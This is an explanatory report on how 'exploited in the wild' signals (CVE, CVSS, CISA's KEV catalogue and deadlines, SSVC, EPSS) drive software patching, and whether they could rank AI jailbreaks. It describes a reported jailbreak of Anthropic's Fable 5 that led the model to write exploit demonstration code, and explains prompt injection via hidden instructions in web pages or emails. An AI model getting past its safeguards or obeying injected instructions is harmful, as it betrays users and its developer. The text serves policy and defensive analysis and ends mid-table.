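# Exploited-in-the-wild signals in software security and their use for AI jailbreaks

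## What do "exploited in the wild" and "jailbreak" mean?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a program's security, and an exploit is the code or procedure for doing so. Security teams call a flaw "exploited in the wild" when real attackers have used it against real targets, not when a researcher has only shown in a test that an attack would work. Software makers publish many more flaws than their customers can repair promptly, and a report of actual attacks is one of the better reasons to repair a flaw sooner.

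AI developers face what looks like a similar problem. They build safeguards to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past those safeguards. Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency either, so several of them, along with policy researchers, have looked to software security for a way to rank jailbreaks.

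### The life of one flaw

OpenSSH is a program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines over a network. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a flaw that attackers exploited in November 2026, hours after its disclosure. Özgün Kültekin, a researcher at Wakefield, found it by using groups of AI agents to build the OpenSSH server in every combination he could think of and send the builds some 17,600 unusual login attempts. In one combination, the server let in users it should have refused. This happened on systems that use a code library called musl and do not check passwords through PAM, the usual Linux module.

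Two old design choices caused this by accident. Accounts that should never accept a password store an asterisk in place of the scrambled password. Since 2012, musl has returned an asterisk as its error signal when a password is longer than 256 bytes, and since 2016, OpenSSH has scrambled the submitted password even for accounts that have no password. An overlong password therefore produces an asterisk that matches the stored one, and the server accepts the login.

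The OpenSSH developers learned of the problem only a day before they released a fix, according to Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc*. They now avoid long embargoes (periods when a flaw is kept secret while a fix is prepared) because AI agents have recently rediscovered the same bugs within hours. On 5 November they published version 10.6p2, and the flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2026-123158. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbering system that gives each flaw one name for everyone to use. Authorised bodies, including Microsoft, GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck, assign the numbers.

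The next stages are usually a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone could exploit the flaw, and then a working exploit, which does so reliably. For this flaw the two were nearly the same, because an attack took one connection and no retries. The testing company Pentest-Tools soon offered its customers an automated exploit, while its product page, *OpenSSH musl*, still showed that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had not listed the flaw as exploited. The gap between the two stages is wider for other flaws. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August 2026, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that their most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. Fake proofs of concept written by AI now appear regularly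 for well-publicised flaws. Someone therefore has to run a public "exploit" before it counts as evidence.

The first observed attack came less than nine hours after the CVE record appeared. Previdian, a threat intelligence firm, detected it on a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract intruders, and confirmed that the attacker had gained full control. Previdian added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities based on only eight attempts, all from one address and all seen by one sensor. CISA did not add it to the government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue until 9 November. By then, other firms had also seen attacks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that GreyNoise saw a group install a backdoor on its decoys and that watchTowr linked attacks to botnets and cryptocurrency.

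"Exploited in the wild" means that someone with a sensor in the right place reported an attack. Observers apply the label at different times and with different amounts of evidence. The absence of a report is even weaker evidence than a report, because proof of an attack often surfaces months later, as NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* points out.

A patch had been available since the first day, but it protected only the machines whose owners installed it. CISA gave federal agencies until 12 November to act, according to Cybernews' *Hackers log in to Linux systems using any long password*. Everyone else had to work out whether they ran an affected system. The flaw affected Alpine Linux but not Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat. It also affected an unknown number of people running container images, which are ready-packed copies of a system that teams download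 and reuse, often without checking what is inside.

Not every flaw goes through these stages in this order. Searchlight Cyber announced a WordPress flaw in July before it had a CVE number, and *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reported attacks the following week. Some flaws never reach the last stages. In March, Copeland stopped issuing patches for a controller that runs supermarket refrigeration. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* reports that when VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, the first attempted attack came an hour and forty minutes after they appeared in the US national database. Owners cannot repair the controller, but they can hide it from the internet or replace it.

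### Why teams have to choose

By the afternoon of 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025 (both figures from Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. The doubled count does not mean that the danger has doubled, because some of the rise comes from cataloguers filling in old records. Epoch AI (2026) also cautions that reporting habits vary a great deal between organisations. For example, the Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes carried back to older versions.

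Attackers use very few of these flaws, though how few depends on who is counting.

- Google's threat researchers saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).
- CISA's additions to its catalogue this year come to about three for every 1,000 flaws reported, by NDTV's count.
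- Microsoft, looking back to 1999, links about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 flaws to real attacks, roughly 0.5%, as Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports.
- VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so and has added 1,363 flaws to its own list this year.
- The group behind EPSS, a system that forecasts exploitation, says attackers eventually use about 5% of all published CVEs, a figure that Trend Micro cites.

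These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Google's number covers flaws that attackers have had at most eight months to exploit. CISA adds only flaws with confirmed exploitation, both old and new. EPSS draws on several networks of sensors and covers all years. On these estimates, attackers will exploit between two and fifty of every 1,000 published flaws, so a team that chose which flaws to fix at random would spend nearly all its time on flaws that won't be exploited.

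Organisations do not fully fix even the small share of flaws that attackers exploit. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 breach report. According to CyberScoop, they had fully repaired 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair had grown from 32 days to 43. Those data come from 2025, before the flood. According to Microsoft, Windows workstations take a median of about two weeks to receive a patch and Windows servers more than a month, while network appliances can go unpatched for over a year.

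Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 shows the size of the sorting job. It fixed nearly 1,100 flaws. Microsoft rated 63 of them critical and reported attacks on one, a spoofing bug in Outlook.

### Severity, likelihood and priority

Three different judgements go into that sorting, and people often run them together.

Severity is how much damage a flaw could do if someone used it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores it from 0 to 10, and the OpenSSH flaw scored 8.1. Likelihood is how probable it is that someone will use the flaw. EPSS estimates this probability for the next 30 days. Priority is what a particular owner should fix first, and it depends as much on the owner's machines as on the flaw. Decision trees such as SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) help set priority by giving an action instead of a score.

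The OpenSSH flaw had the same severity score for everyone, but its urgency varied widely between systems. On an Alpine server that ran the official cloud image and was open to the internet, it gave an attacker full control, so the owner needed to act that day. The attack didn't work on the same server if password logins were switched off, and Debian users didn't need to act at all.

Severe flaws are somewhat more likely to be exploited, because attackers want control of a system and severe flaws tend to provide it. In Microsoft's data, flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server make up 20% of all disclosures but 37% of those used in attacks. Cross-site scripting, a common weakness in web pages, makes up 15% of disclosures but only 4% of those used in attacks. This tendency is too weak to predict whether a particular flaw will be exploited. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*,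 therefore recommends considering exploitation data, the exposure of the machine and the effect on the business alongside the severity score.

### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and uses "bypass" as a synonym for "jailbreak". A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving help its developer wants to withhold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, layers several safeguards. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, restricts who has access, and reviews past use for patterns of abuse.

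Anthropic also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect a conversation as it happens and block requests or answers they classify as harmful. A classifier can miss harmful requests or block innocent ones, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably innocent. The company calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more real attacks but annoys more legitimate users. Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had the widest margin the company had used up to then.

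The best-known jailbreak of the year also involved Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, argued that the matter had been minor from the start because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. During the suspension, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the severity as still contested. In software security terms, Amazon's researchers had produced a proof of concept. Their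 work was testing, and it does not show whether any attacker had used the method.

Jailbreaks differ most in how much blocked behaviour they release. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which intrude only on the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which release one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which release a whole class. CNAS describes a universal jailbreak as additional text that works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. An earlier Anthropic document, on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, is stricter in requiring detailed and accurate answers to most questions, but looser in requiring them only within a single domain. A method that unlocked nearly all hacking requests but no chemistry requests would be universal under Anthropic's definition, but might not be under a strict reading of CNAS's. Whether a model has a "universal jailbreak" can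 therefore depend on the definition used. Here, the term means any jailbreak that works across a wide range of blocked requests.

### Prompt injection and ordinary flaws in AI products

Two other kinds of attack on AI systems are also often called jailbreaks. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts on them. The person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, and the target is the developer's safeguard. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* uses the term in this sense, describing jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users to get past guardrails. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim, and the attacker may request something that no safeguard forbids, such as forwarding a file.

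Usage of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" varies. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* treats them as synonyms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, counts jailbreaking as one technique within prompt injection. This report distinguishes them because they leave traces in different places and need different fixes.

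The other category close to jailbreaks is the ordinary software flaw in an AI product. Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Attackers have used a handful, including one in LiteLLM, a program for serving models, that let them take over the host machine. Such flaws get CVE numbers and patches like any others, and exploiting them need not involve the model's safeguards. The distinction is less clear in some tools that link models to other programs, where attackers have used prompt injection to reach a component that runs code. But a CVE in an AI product is not a record of a jailbreak, and counting it as one would make the existing catalogues look much better suited to jailbreaks than they are.

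### The comparison to test

Signals of exploitation can help with jailbreaks only if each stage in the life of a software flaw has a counterpart among jailbreaks. The natural candidates follow, with the assumptions behind each.

| Software security | AI models | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Weakness in a safeguard | Someone can isolate the weakness and give it a stable identity |
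| Exploit | Prompt or method | It works again when another person tries it |
| Public exploit code | Published prompt | Publication puts the attack within reach of more people |
| Observed attack | Observed misuse | Someone can see the misuse, recognise it and report it |
| Patch | Classifier update or retraining | The change closes the weakness as well as blocking the reported prompt |

In this scheme a jailbreak corresponds to an exploit, although people often call it a vulnerability. The third row combines two levels that CNAS separates, an openly published technique and an openly published prompt. Software teams would recognise a similar difference between a written description of a flaw and working exploit code.

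The table has no row for installation by each owner because a developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguard once for all users. Cloud companies update their software the same way. They often fix flaws without requesting a CVE, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is closer to installed software because its developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

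Anthropic itself compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, but adds in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch. That casts some doubt on the first and last rows. Is each of the five pairs similar enough that a signal that works in the left column would also work in the middle one?

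## How does evidence of exploitation change which software flaws are patched first?

Evidence that attackers are using a flaw reaches patching teams mainly through the CVSS severity score, which teams can adjust to reflect what attackers are doing, and the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of exploited flaws, which comes with deadlines for US federal agencies. Most organisations skip the optional score adjustment, so the KEV catalogue probably does more to change which flaws are patched first.

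### Exploit maturity in CVSS

CVSS begins with a base score, which reflects fixed properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much control it gives. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard, also provides a metric for exploitation, whose value can change from week to week. In version 3.1, this metric is called Exploit Code Maturity, and it multiplies the base score. The definitions below come from *Exploit Maturity*, a reference page by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The last column applies each multiplier to a base score of 9.8 and leaves the other optional metrics unset.

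| Version 3.1 value | Meaning | Multiplier | 9.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | No exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical | 0.91 | 9.0 |
| Proof-of-Concept | Code exists, but a skilled attacker may have to rework it | 0.94 | 9.3 |
| Functional | The code works in most situations where the flaw exists | 0.97 | 9.6 |
| High | The code works every time or spreads by itself, or attackers need no code and the method is widely known | 1.00 | 9.8 |
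| Not Defined | Nobody has set the metric | 1.00 | 9.8 |

Even a flaw with no known exploit code keeps 91% of its score, so a 9.8 falls only to 9.0, which is still critical. These values also reflect the quality of the exploit code more than whether anyone has used it in an attack.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) brought attacks into the definition. The metric is now called Exploit Maturity and has four values:

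- **Attacked:** someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or tools that simplify exploitation exist, publicly or privately.
- **Proof-of-Concept:** exploit code is public, but the analyst knows of no attacks and no such tools.
- **Unreported:** the analyst knows of no public exploit code, no attacks and no such tools.
- **Not Defined:** the analyst has no reliable threat intelligence. The flaw gets the same score as if it were Attacked.

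A flaw might let anyone take complete control of a machine over the internet, without an account or a victim's help, but do no direct harm to other systems. Its vector, the string that records the answer to each CVSS question, would be `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. This flaw scores 9.3 (critical) when its exploit maturity is Attacked, 8.9 (high) when it is Proof-of-Concept and 8.1 (high) when it is Unreported. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.2 points here, but it differs from one vector to another because version 4.0 has no fixed multiplier.

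Under the rule for Not Defined, a base score already assumes that attackers are using the flaw, so news of an attack cannot raise it. Evidence changes a score only when a team has checked the flaw, found no attacks and lowered its score. Teams must do this themselves, because software makers and public databases normally supply only base scores. FIRST recommends automating the updates and using several sources of threat intelligence, since many have gaps. Most organisations rely on base scores because anything fuller takes too much work, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). They therefore give the same score to a flaw under attack and an equally severe flaw that attackers ignore.

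Teams that do set the metric can still disagree. "Attacked" includes flaws that nobody has attacked but for which someone has built a toolkit. "Unreported" depends on what the analyst knows, so two analysts with different data feeds could honestly score the example at 9.3 and 8.1. The standard distinguishes an analyst who has looked and found nothing from one who has no reliable information. The KEV catalogue doesn't show whether a flaw is missing because CISA weighed a report of an attack and rejected it or because it never received one.

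### How a flaw gets into the KEV catalogue

CISA created the catalogue in November 2021 through a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. The directive, *BOD 22-01*, justified the list on the grounds that severity scores were a weak guide to which flaws to patch first. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws. Many flaws with high or critical scores had been exploited only in laboratories, while some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws, including ones with medium or low scores.

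To enter the catalogue, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker.

The second condition requires the most judgement. CISA gets most of its evidence from security companies, researchers and partner governments, and its staff meet whoever reports an attack to go over what they saw. They accept a software maker's advisory as accurate. When a news site or an unconnected security company reports attacks, they trace the claim back to its source. If they are not fully convinced, they leave the flaw off the list and keep an internal note in case better evidence arrives. CISA also buys threat data, including detections from honeypots, and adds flaws it finds while responding to incidents.

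CISA does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, security research, or a proof of concept on its own as exploitation. It also does not need to see a proof of concept before it lists a flaw. If a flaw has reliable public exploit code but no known attacks, CISA will not add it to the catalogue, although the CVSS metric scores it higher than a flaw with no exploit code.

A listing records that a flaw has been exploited at some point, though the attacks may have stopped. CISA adds old flaws when good evidence turns up, because it does not assume that owners have patched or retired old products. It removes a flaw only if the maker's update causes worse trouble than the flaw, and puts it back once the maker has corrected the update. As a result, the catalogue rarely shrinks. It holds roughly 1,665 entries by the undated count in SecPod's *CISA KEV*, up from the 1,000 or so that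 CISA reviewed in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. An entry doesn't show how many attacks took place, so a flaw that one group used against one victim is listed alongside flaws that criminals use every day.

### From a flat deadline to a table

Directive 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, although CISA could change those periods when the risk was grave. An agency that could not apply the remedy in time had to take the affected machine off its network. Agencies also had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed deadlines. An older order, Directive 19-02, separately covered critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems.

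On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both orders with Directive 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the use of AI by attackers as one reason, since it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The deadline now depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
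4. Does exploitation give the attacker total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE through its Vulnrichment data service. Only the agency can answer the first, because the answer differs from machine to machine. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. The table below pairs them so that each row shows how a KEV listing changes the treatment of an otherwise identical flaw.

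| Machine exposed? | Exploit automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
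| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

A KEV listing shortens the deadline more than any other single factor. A listing alone sets a deadline of 14 days, while exposure alone or automation alone sets one of 60 days. Total control alone lets the agency wait until the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild. The 14-day deadline used to apply to newer flaws and is now the maximum for every listed flaw.

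Other factors can outweigh evidence of exploitation, however. An automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine must be fixed within three days even if nobody has reported an attack, while half of the combinations for flaws listed as exploited allow 14 days. For these most dangerous flaws, a listing adds a forensic check but does not shorten the deadline. A listing shortens the deadline most for automatable flaws that give total control of internal machines, from 60 days to three.

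Some summaries overstate the effect. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, describes the three-day deadline as applying to every listed flaw that gives total control, wherever the machine is. CERT/CC's table allows 14 days for such a flaw when the machine is internal and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

Taking a machine off the internet may also extend an agency's deadline, and a new KEV listing can shorten it.

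### What the directive takes from SSVC

The directive's table is a simplified form of SSVC, the decision-tree method from Carnegie Mellon University. CISA's earlier, fuller version, described in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, uses five inputs to reach one of four decisions. The inputs are exploitation status, technical impact, automatability, how far the organisation's mission depends on the system, and the effect on public well-being. "Track" and "Track*" both leave a flaw on the normal update schedule, but "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for a faster repair, and "Act" calls for involving the organisation's leaders and repairing the flaw as soon as possible.

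Directive 26-04 drops mission and public well-being as inputs and adds exposure. This makes the answers easier to check and automate, but it takes less account of what a machine is used for. If the four answers match, a server that supports hospital care gets the same deadline as one that hosts a staff newsletter.

The new table also simplifies the exploitation categories. SSVC has three (none, public proof of concept and active exploitation), while the directive uses only whether a flaw is listed in KEV. Public exploit code therefore has no direct effect on a federal deadline. It may help to show that attackers can automate an exploit, but an agency doesn't have to patch faster until CISA lists the flaw or changes one of its other answers in the table. This spares agencies from chasing the many published "exploits" that don't work, but it also gives up an early warning, because public code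 lets unskilled attackers use a flaw and often appears before anyone confirms an attack.

### The forensic check

A patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. An update to OpenSSH, for example, would not normally remove the backdoor that GreyNoise saw intruders install. For the most serious listed flaws, agencies must therefore also do what CISA calls forensic triage, a quick check of the machine for signs of compromise. This is the only part of the directive that can be triggered solely by evidence of exploitation.

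Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's timeline for the check, which starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, an agency should work out whether the flaw requires a check and, if so, call in its response team. During the first day, it saves the contents of memory, which are lost when a machine is switched off, then applies the patch and begins to isolate affected systems. On the second day, analysts look for unauthorised access, stolen data and movement to other machines, and they report by the end of the third day.

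The guidance for the first day is to collect evidence before patching, because patching and restarting a machine immediately may destroy evidence that staff need. This order leaves the flaw open for longer.

### Two flaws in the table

Attacks on the OpenSSH flaw from November are easy to automate and give attackers full control. For an Alpine Linux server open to the internet, the table allows three days to patch even before any report of an attack. After CISA listed the flaw on 9 November, the period stayed at three days, consistent with CISA's due date of 12 November, but the server also needed a forensic check.

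Before CISA listed the flaw, the deadline for patching it on an internal Alpine server that outsiders could not reach would have been 60 days. After the listing, the deadline would have been three days, and the check would also have been required. Moving an exposed server behind a firewall would still have been sensible, but after the listing it would not have extended the deadline.

CVE-2015-3246, by contrast, is a flaw in libuser, a Linux component for managing user accounts, and is useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine. According to Compliance Hub (2026), CISA listed it in August 2026 with a two-week deadline. For a listed flaw on an internal machine, the table gives 14 days whether the flaw yields partial or total control, assuming that attackers cannot automate the whole attack. Without the listing, which followed a report of real attacks, an agency could have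 left the eleven-year-old flaw unpatched until its next system upgrade.

### Can organisations keep up?

Verizon reports a median repair time of 43 days for KEV flaws, about three times the old two-week deadline. Qualys, a security company that supplied the data, analysed more than a billion repair records spanning four editions of Verizon's report.

Slow repair does not show that the catalogue has failed. CISA's directives bind more than a hundred agencies, but nearly all the organisations in Verizon's study were free to ignore the deadlines. The figures also cover only listed flaws. A fair test would compare them with repair times for similar unlisted flaws, which organisations might well patch even more slowly. The figures do show that knowing about an attack does not by itself get a machine patched.

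The type of device is part of the reason. Tenable estimates that owners take 36 days to fix half of the flaws on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances. These figures are not specific to exploited flaws, but they suggest that a three-day deadline will be hardest to meet on firewalls and similar devices, many of which are exposed to the internet.

CISA expects the new rules to reduce agencies' patching work overall. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports officials as saying that, at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, a former KEV section chief at CISA who now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Tenable's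 data give his view some support. *Operationalize CISA BOD 26-04 with Tenable One* reports that 83% of actively exploited flaws give an attacker total control. Any such flaw in the catalogue gets a three-day deadline and requires a forensic check if it is on an exposed machine.

CISA's 1% is a share of all vulnerabilities on an agency's machines, most of which nobody attacks, while Tenable's 83% is a share of only the few that are exploited, so both can be right. If so, agencies will have short lists of urgent work but will often find new items on them. CISA's percentage also comes from a single agency and predates the surge in published flaws in the second half of 2026.

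The deadlines run in calendar days and are shorter than those at most mature companies, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). An agency that learns on a Friday of a flaw it must patch within three days has until Monday. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says the schedule borders on unrealistic. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply, so no results exist yet.

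### Late and missing entries

Even an agency that met every deadline would often be acting after the first attacks. CISA commits to updating the catalogue within 24 hours of known exploitation evidence, but first an attack has to happen, someone has to see it, and CISA has to accept the report. For the OpenSSH flaw, this took about four days from the first attack that Previdian recorded. runZero found that ready-made exploit tools often appeared days, weeks or even years before the KEV listing. In one case, the CVE record, the tool and the listing all appeared on the same day.

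A delay of a few days matters because attackers tend to start early. In the FAQ to Directive 22-01, CISA says that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. If those proportions still hold, the catalogue offers little protection against the first attacks on a typical exploited flaw. It is more useful against later attacks, which can continue for years where owners do not patch.

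Other exploited flaws never reach the catalogue. At CISA's rate of additions, the catalogue would gain around 300 flaws in 2026 up to mid-November, so VulnCheck's own list is growing more than four times as fast. Some of the gap may arise because VulnCheck accepts weaker evidence, as Previdian did for the OpenSSH flaw.

The rest comes partly from CISA's other conditions. CISA leaves out exploited flaws that have no CVE number, which excludes many flaws in cloud services, and those with no clear remedy. The second exclusion makes sense for a list of repair orders, since an agency cannot install a patch that does not exist, but it makes the catalogue a less complete record of what attackers do. Because CISA trusts makers' advisories, the list may also over-represent products whose makers are open about attacks.

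The federal table also rates flaws one at a time, although attackers can combine them. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* describes a flaw in an IBM web server and another in Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use to check identities. Neither is in the catalogue, and the table defers both, but together they would let an attacker move from the internet into the centre of a network. Securin sells a competing ranking, but the weakness it describes also led CISA to distrust severity scores in 2021.

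A flaw's absence from CISA's list is therefore hard to interpret. CISA warns that a flaw without evidence of current exploitation may still be exploited later. Directive 22-01 did not release agencies from their other duties to patch unlisted flaws, but under Directive 26-04 an unlisted flaw can have a later deadline, or none before the next upgrade. For an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal machine, listing brings the deadline forward by 57 days and adds a forensic check. Wiley Rein's lawyers object that the guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

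The other three questions reduce this risk, because an exposed and easily automated flaw gets an early deadline even if no one has reported an attack. They help less with internal machines, where honeypots on the public internet are also least likely to reveal what attackers are doing. A team that wants to estimate the danger of flaws with no recorded attacks has to use a forecast such as EPSS.

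## How is future exploitation of software flaws predicted, and how well?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to forecast exploitation over the next 30 days. FIRST releases new scores for every published flaw each day, free of charge. In the developers' tests, a team that followed EPSS could patch about as many exploited flaws as a team that patched everything with a high severity score, with roughly an eighth of the work. An independent study found that flaws seldom had high EPSS scores before CISA listed them as exploited.

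### How EPSS produces a score

EPSS predicts "exploitation activity". *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes the third version of the model, defines this broadly as any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt failed or the target machine didn't have the flaw. For example, it includes automated attacks on servers patched years ago.

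Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise supplied the attack records for that version. They run honeypots and intrusion detection systems, most of which compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks. For each flaw and each day, the developers enter "yes" if any source detected an attempt and "no" otherwise. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they collected 6.4 million "yes" entries, which covered 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

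The model then looks for features that attacked flaws have in common. Version 3 used 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including:

- whether exploit code is available on GitHub, on Exploit-DB or in Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits
- whether tools that security testers use can scan for the flaw
- how often people mentioned it on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days
- which company makes the product (more than 1,000 of the inputs)
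- the type of weakness, key phrases in the description and the answers to the CVSS questions
- the age of the CVE record and the number of references in it

The learning method, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees. Each tree groups the flaws by traits such as whether exploit code is public, and each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. The developers trained the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, then tested its forecasts against attacks recorded in December 2022.

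Inputs about public exploit code were the most influential group, and the number of references in the CVE record was the most influential single input. These inputs correlate with exploitation but do not necessarily cause it. Many references show that a flaw has attracted attention, but adding another would not make attackers more interested.

The model's inputs mostly exclude records of past attacks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper by researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, and CISA, reports FIRST's explanation. When the developers added past attacks, the model gave low scores to every flaw with none on record, because it treated those flaws as never attacked. FIRST therefore advises teams to ignore the score once they have evidence of exploitation. Mell and Spring say the model does not account for past exploitation, which is slightly exaggerated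 for version 3, because that version used a flaw's presence in the KEV catalogue as an input.

The result is a probability between 0 and 1, along with a percentile that ranks the flaw against all others. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw that has a 90.534% chance of exploitation and ranks above 95% of other flaws. The two numbers can be much further apart. In the December 2022 test, 7.3% of flaws scored 0.088 or higher. A flaw with exactly that score was therefore at about the 93rd percentile but had less than a 9% chance of attack, so anyone who mistook the percentile for a probability would overestimate the danger about tenfold.

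### Versions 1 to 5

| Version | Released | Inputs and method | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2021 | 16 inputs, logistic regression | Forecast attacks in the first year after publication |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 inputs, XGBoost | Forecast attacks in the next 30 days |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs, XGBoost | More sources of attack data |
| 4 | March 2025 | Machine learning, with web mentions among the new inputs | Attack data from malware and from software on individual machines |
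| 5 | June 2026 | Machine learning, with better detection of exploit code | New optimisation and calibration |

Version 1 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, so a company could score a flaw that had no CVE number yet. Version 2 used a central model that made better forecasts, but companies could no longer score such flaws themselves. The forecast window is 30 days because users said they planned repairs around the next round of patches and had little use for a one-year forecast.

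The attack data also grew. Version 3's sources recorded exploitation attempts against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that now trains the model, reports about 12,000 a month.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims that version 5 scores 23% higher than version 4 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. On data for 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. A team using version 5 would not necessarily catch 23% more exploited flaws, because that depends on how many flaws the team can fix. The comparison also covers a single date, and the company ran it on its own model.

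Version 3 earlier scored 0.779 on what appears to be the same kind of measure, up from 0.429 for version 2. The tests of versions 3 and 5 used different flaws and attack data, so version 5's lower score does not show that it is worse.

### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a rule for choosing flaws works. Coverage (recall, in statistics) is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency (precision) is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

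Suppose a company has 10,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 400 of them in the next month. The figures below are invented, but the first two rows are close to published results.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
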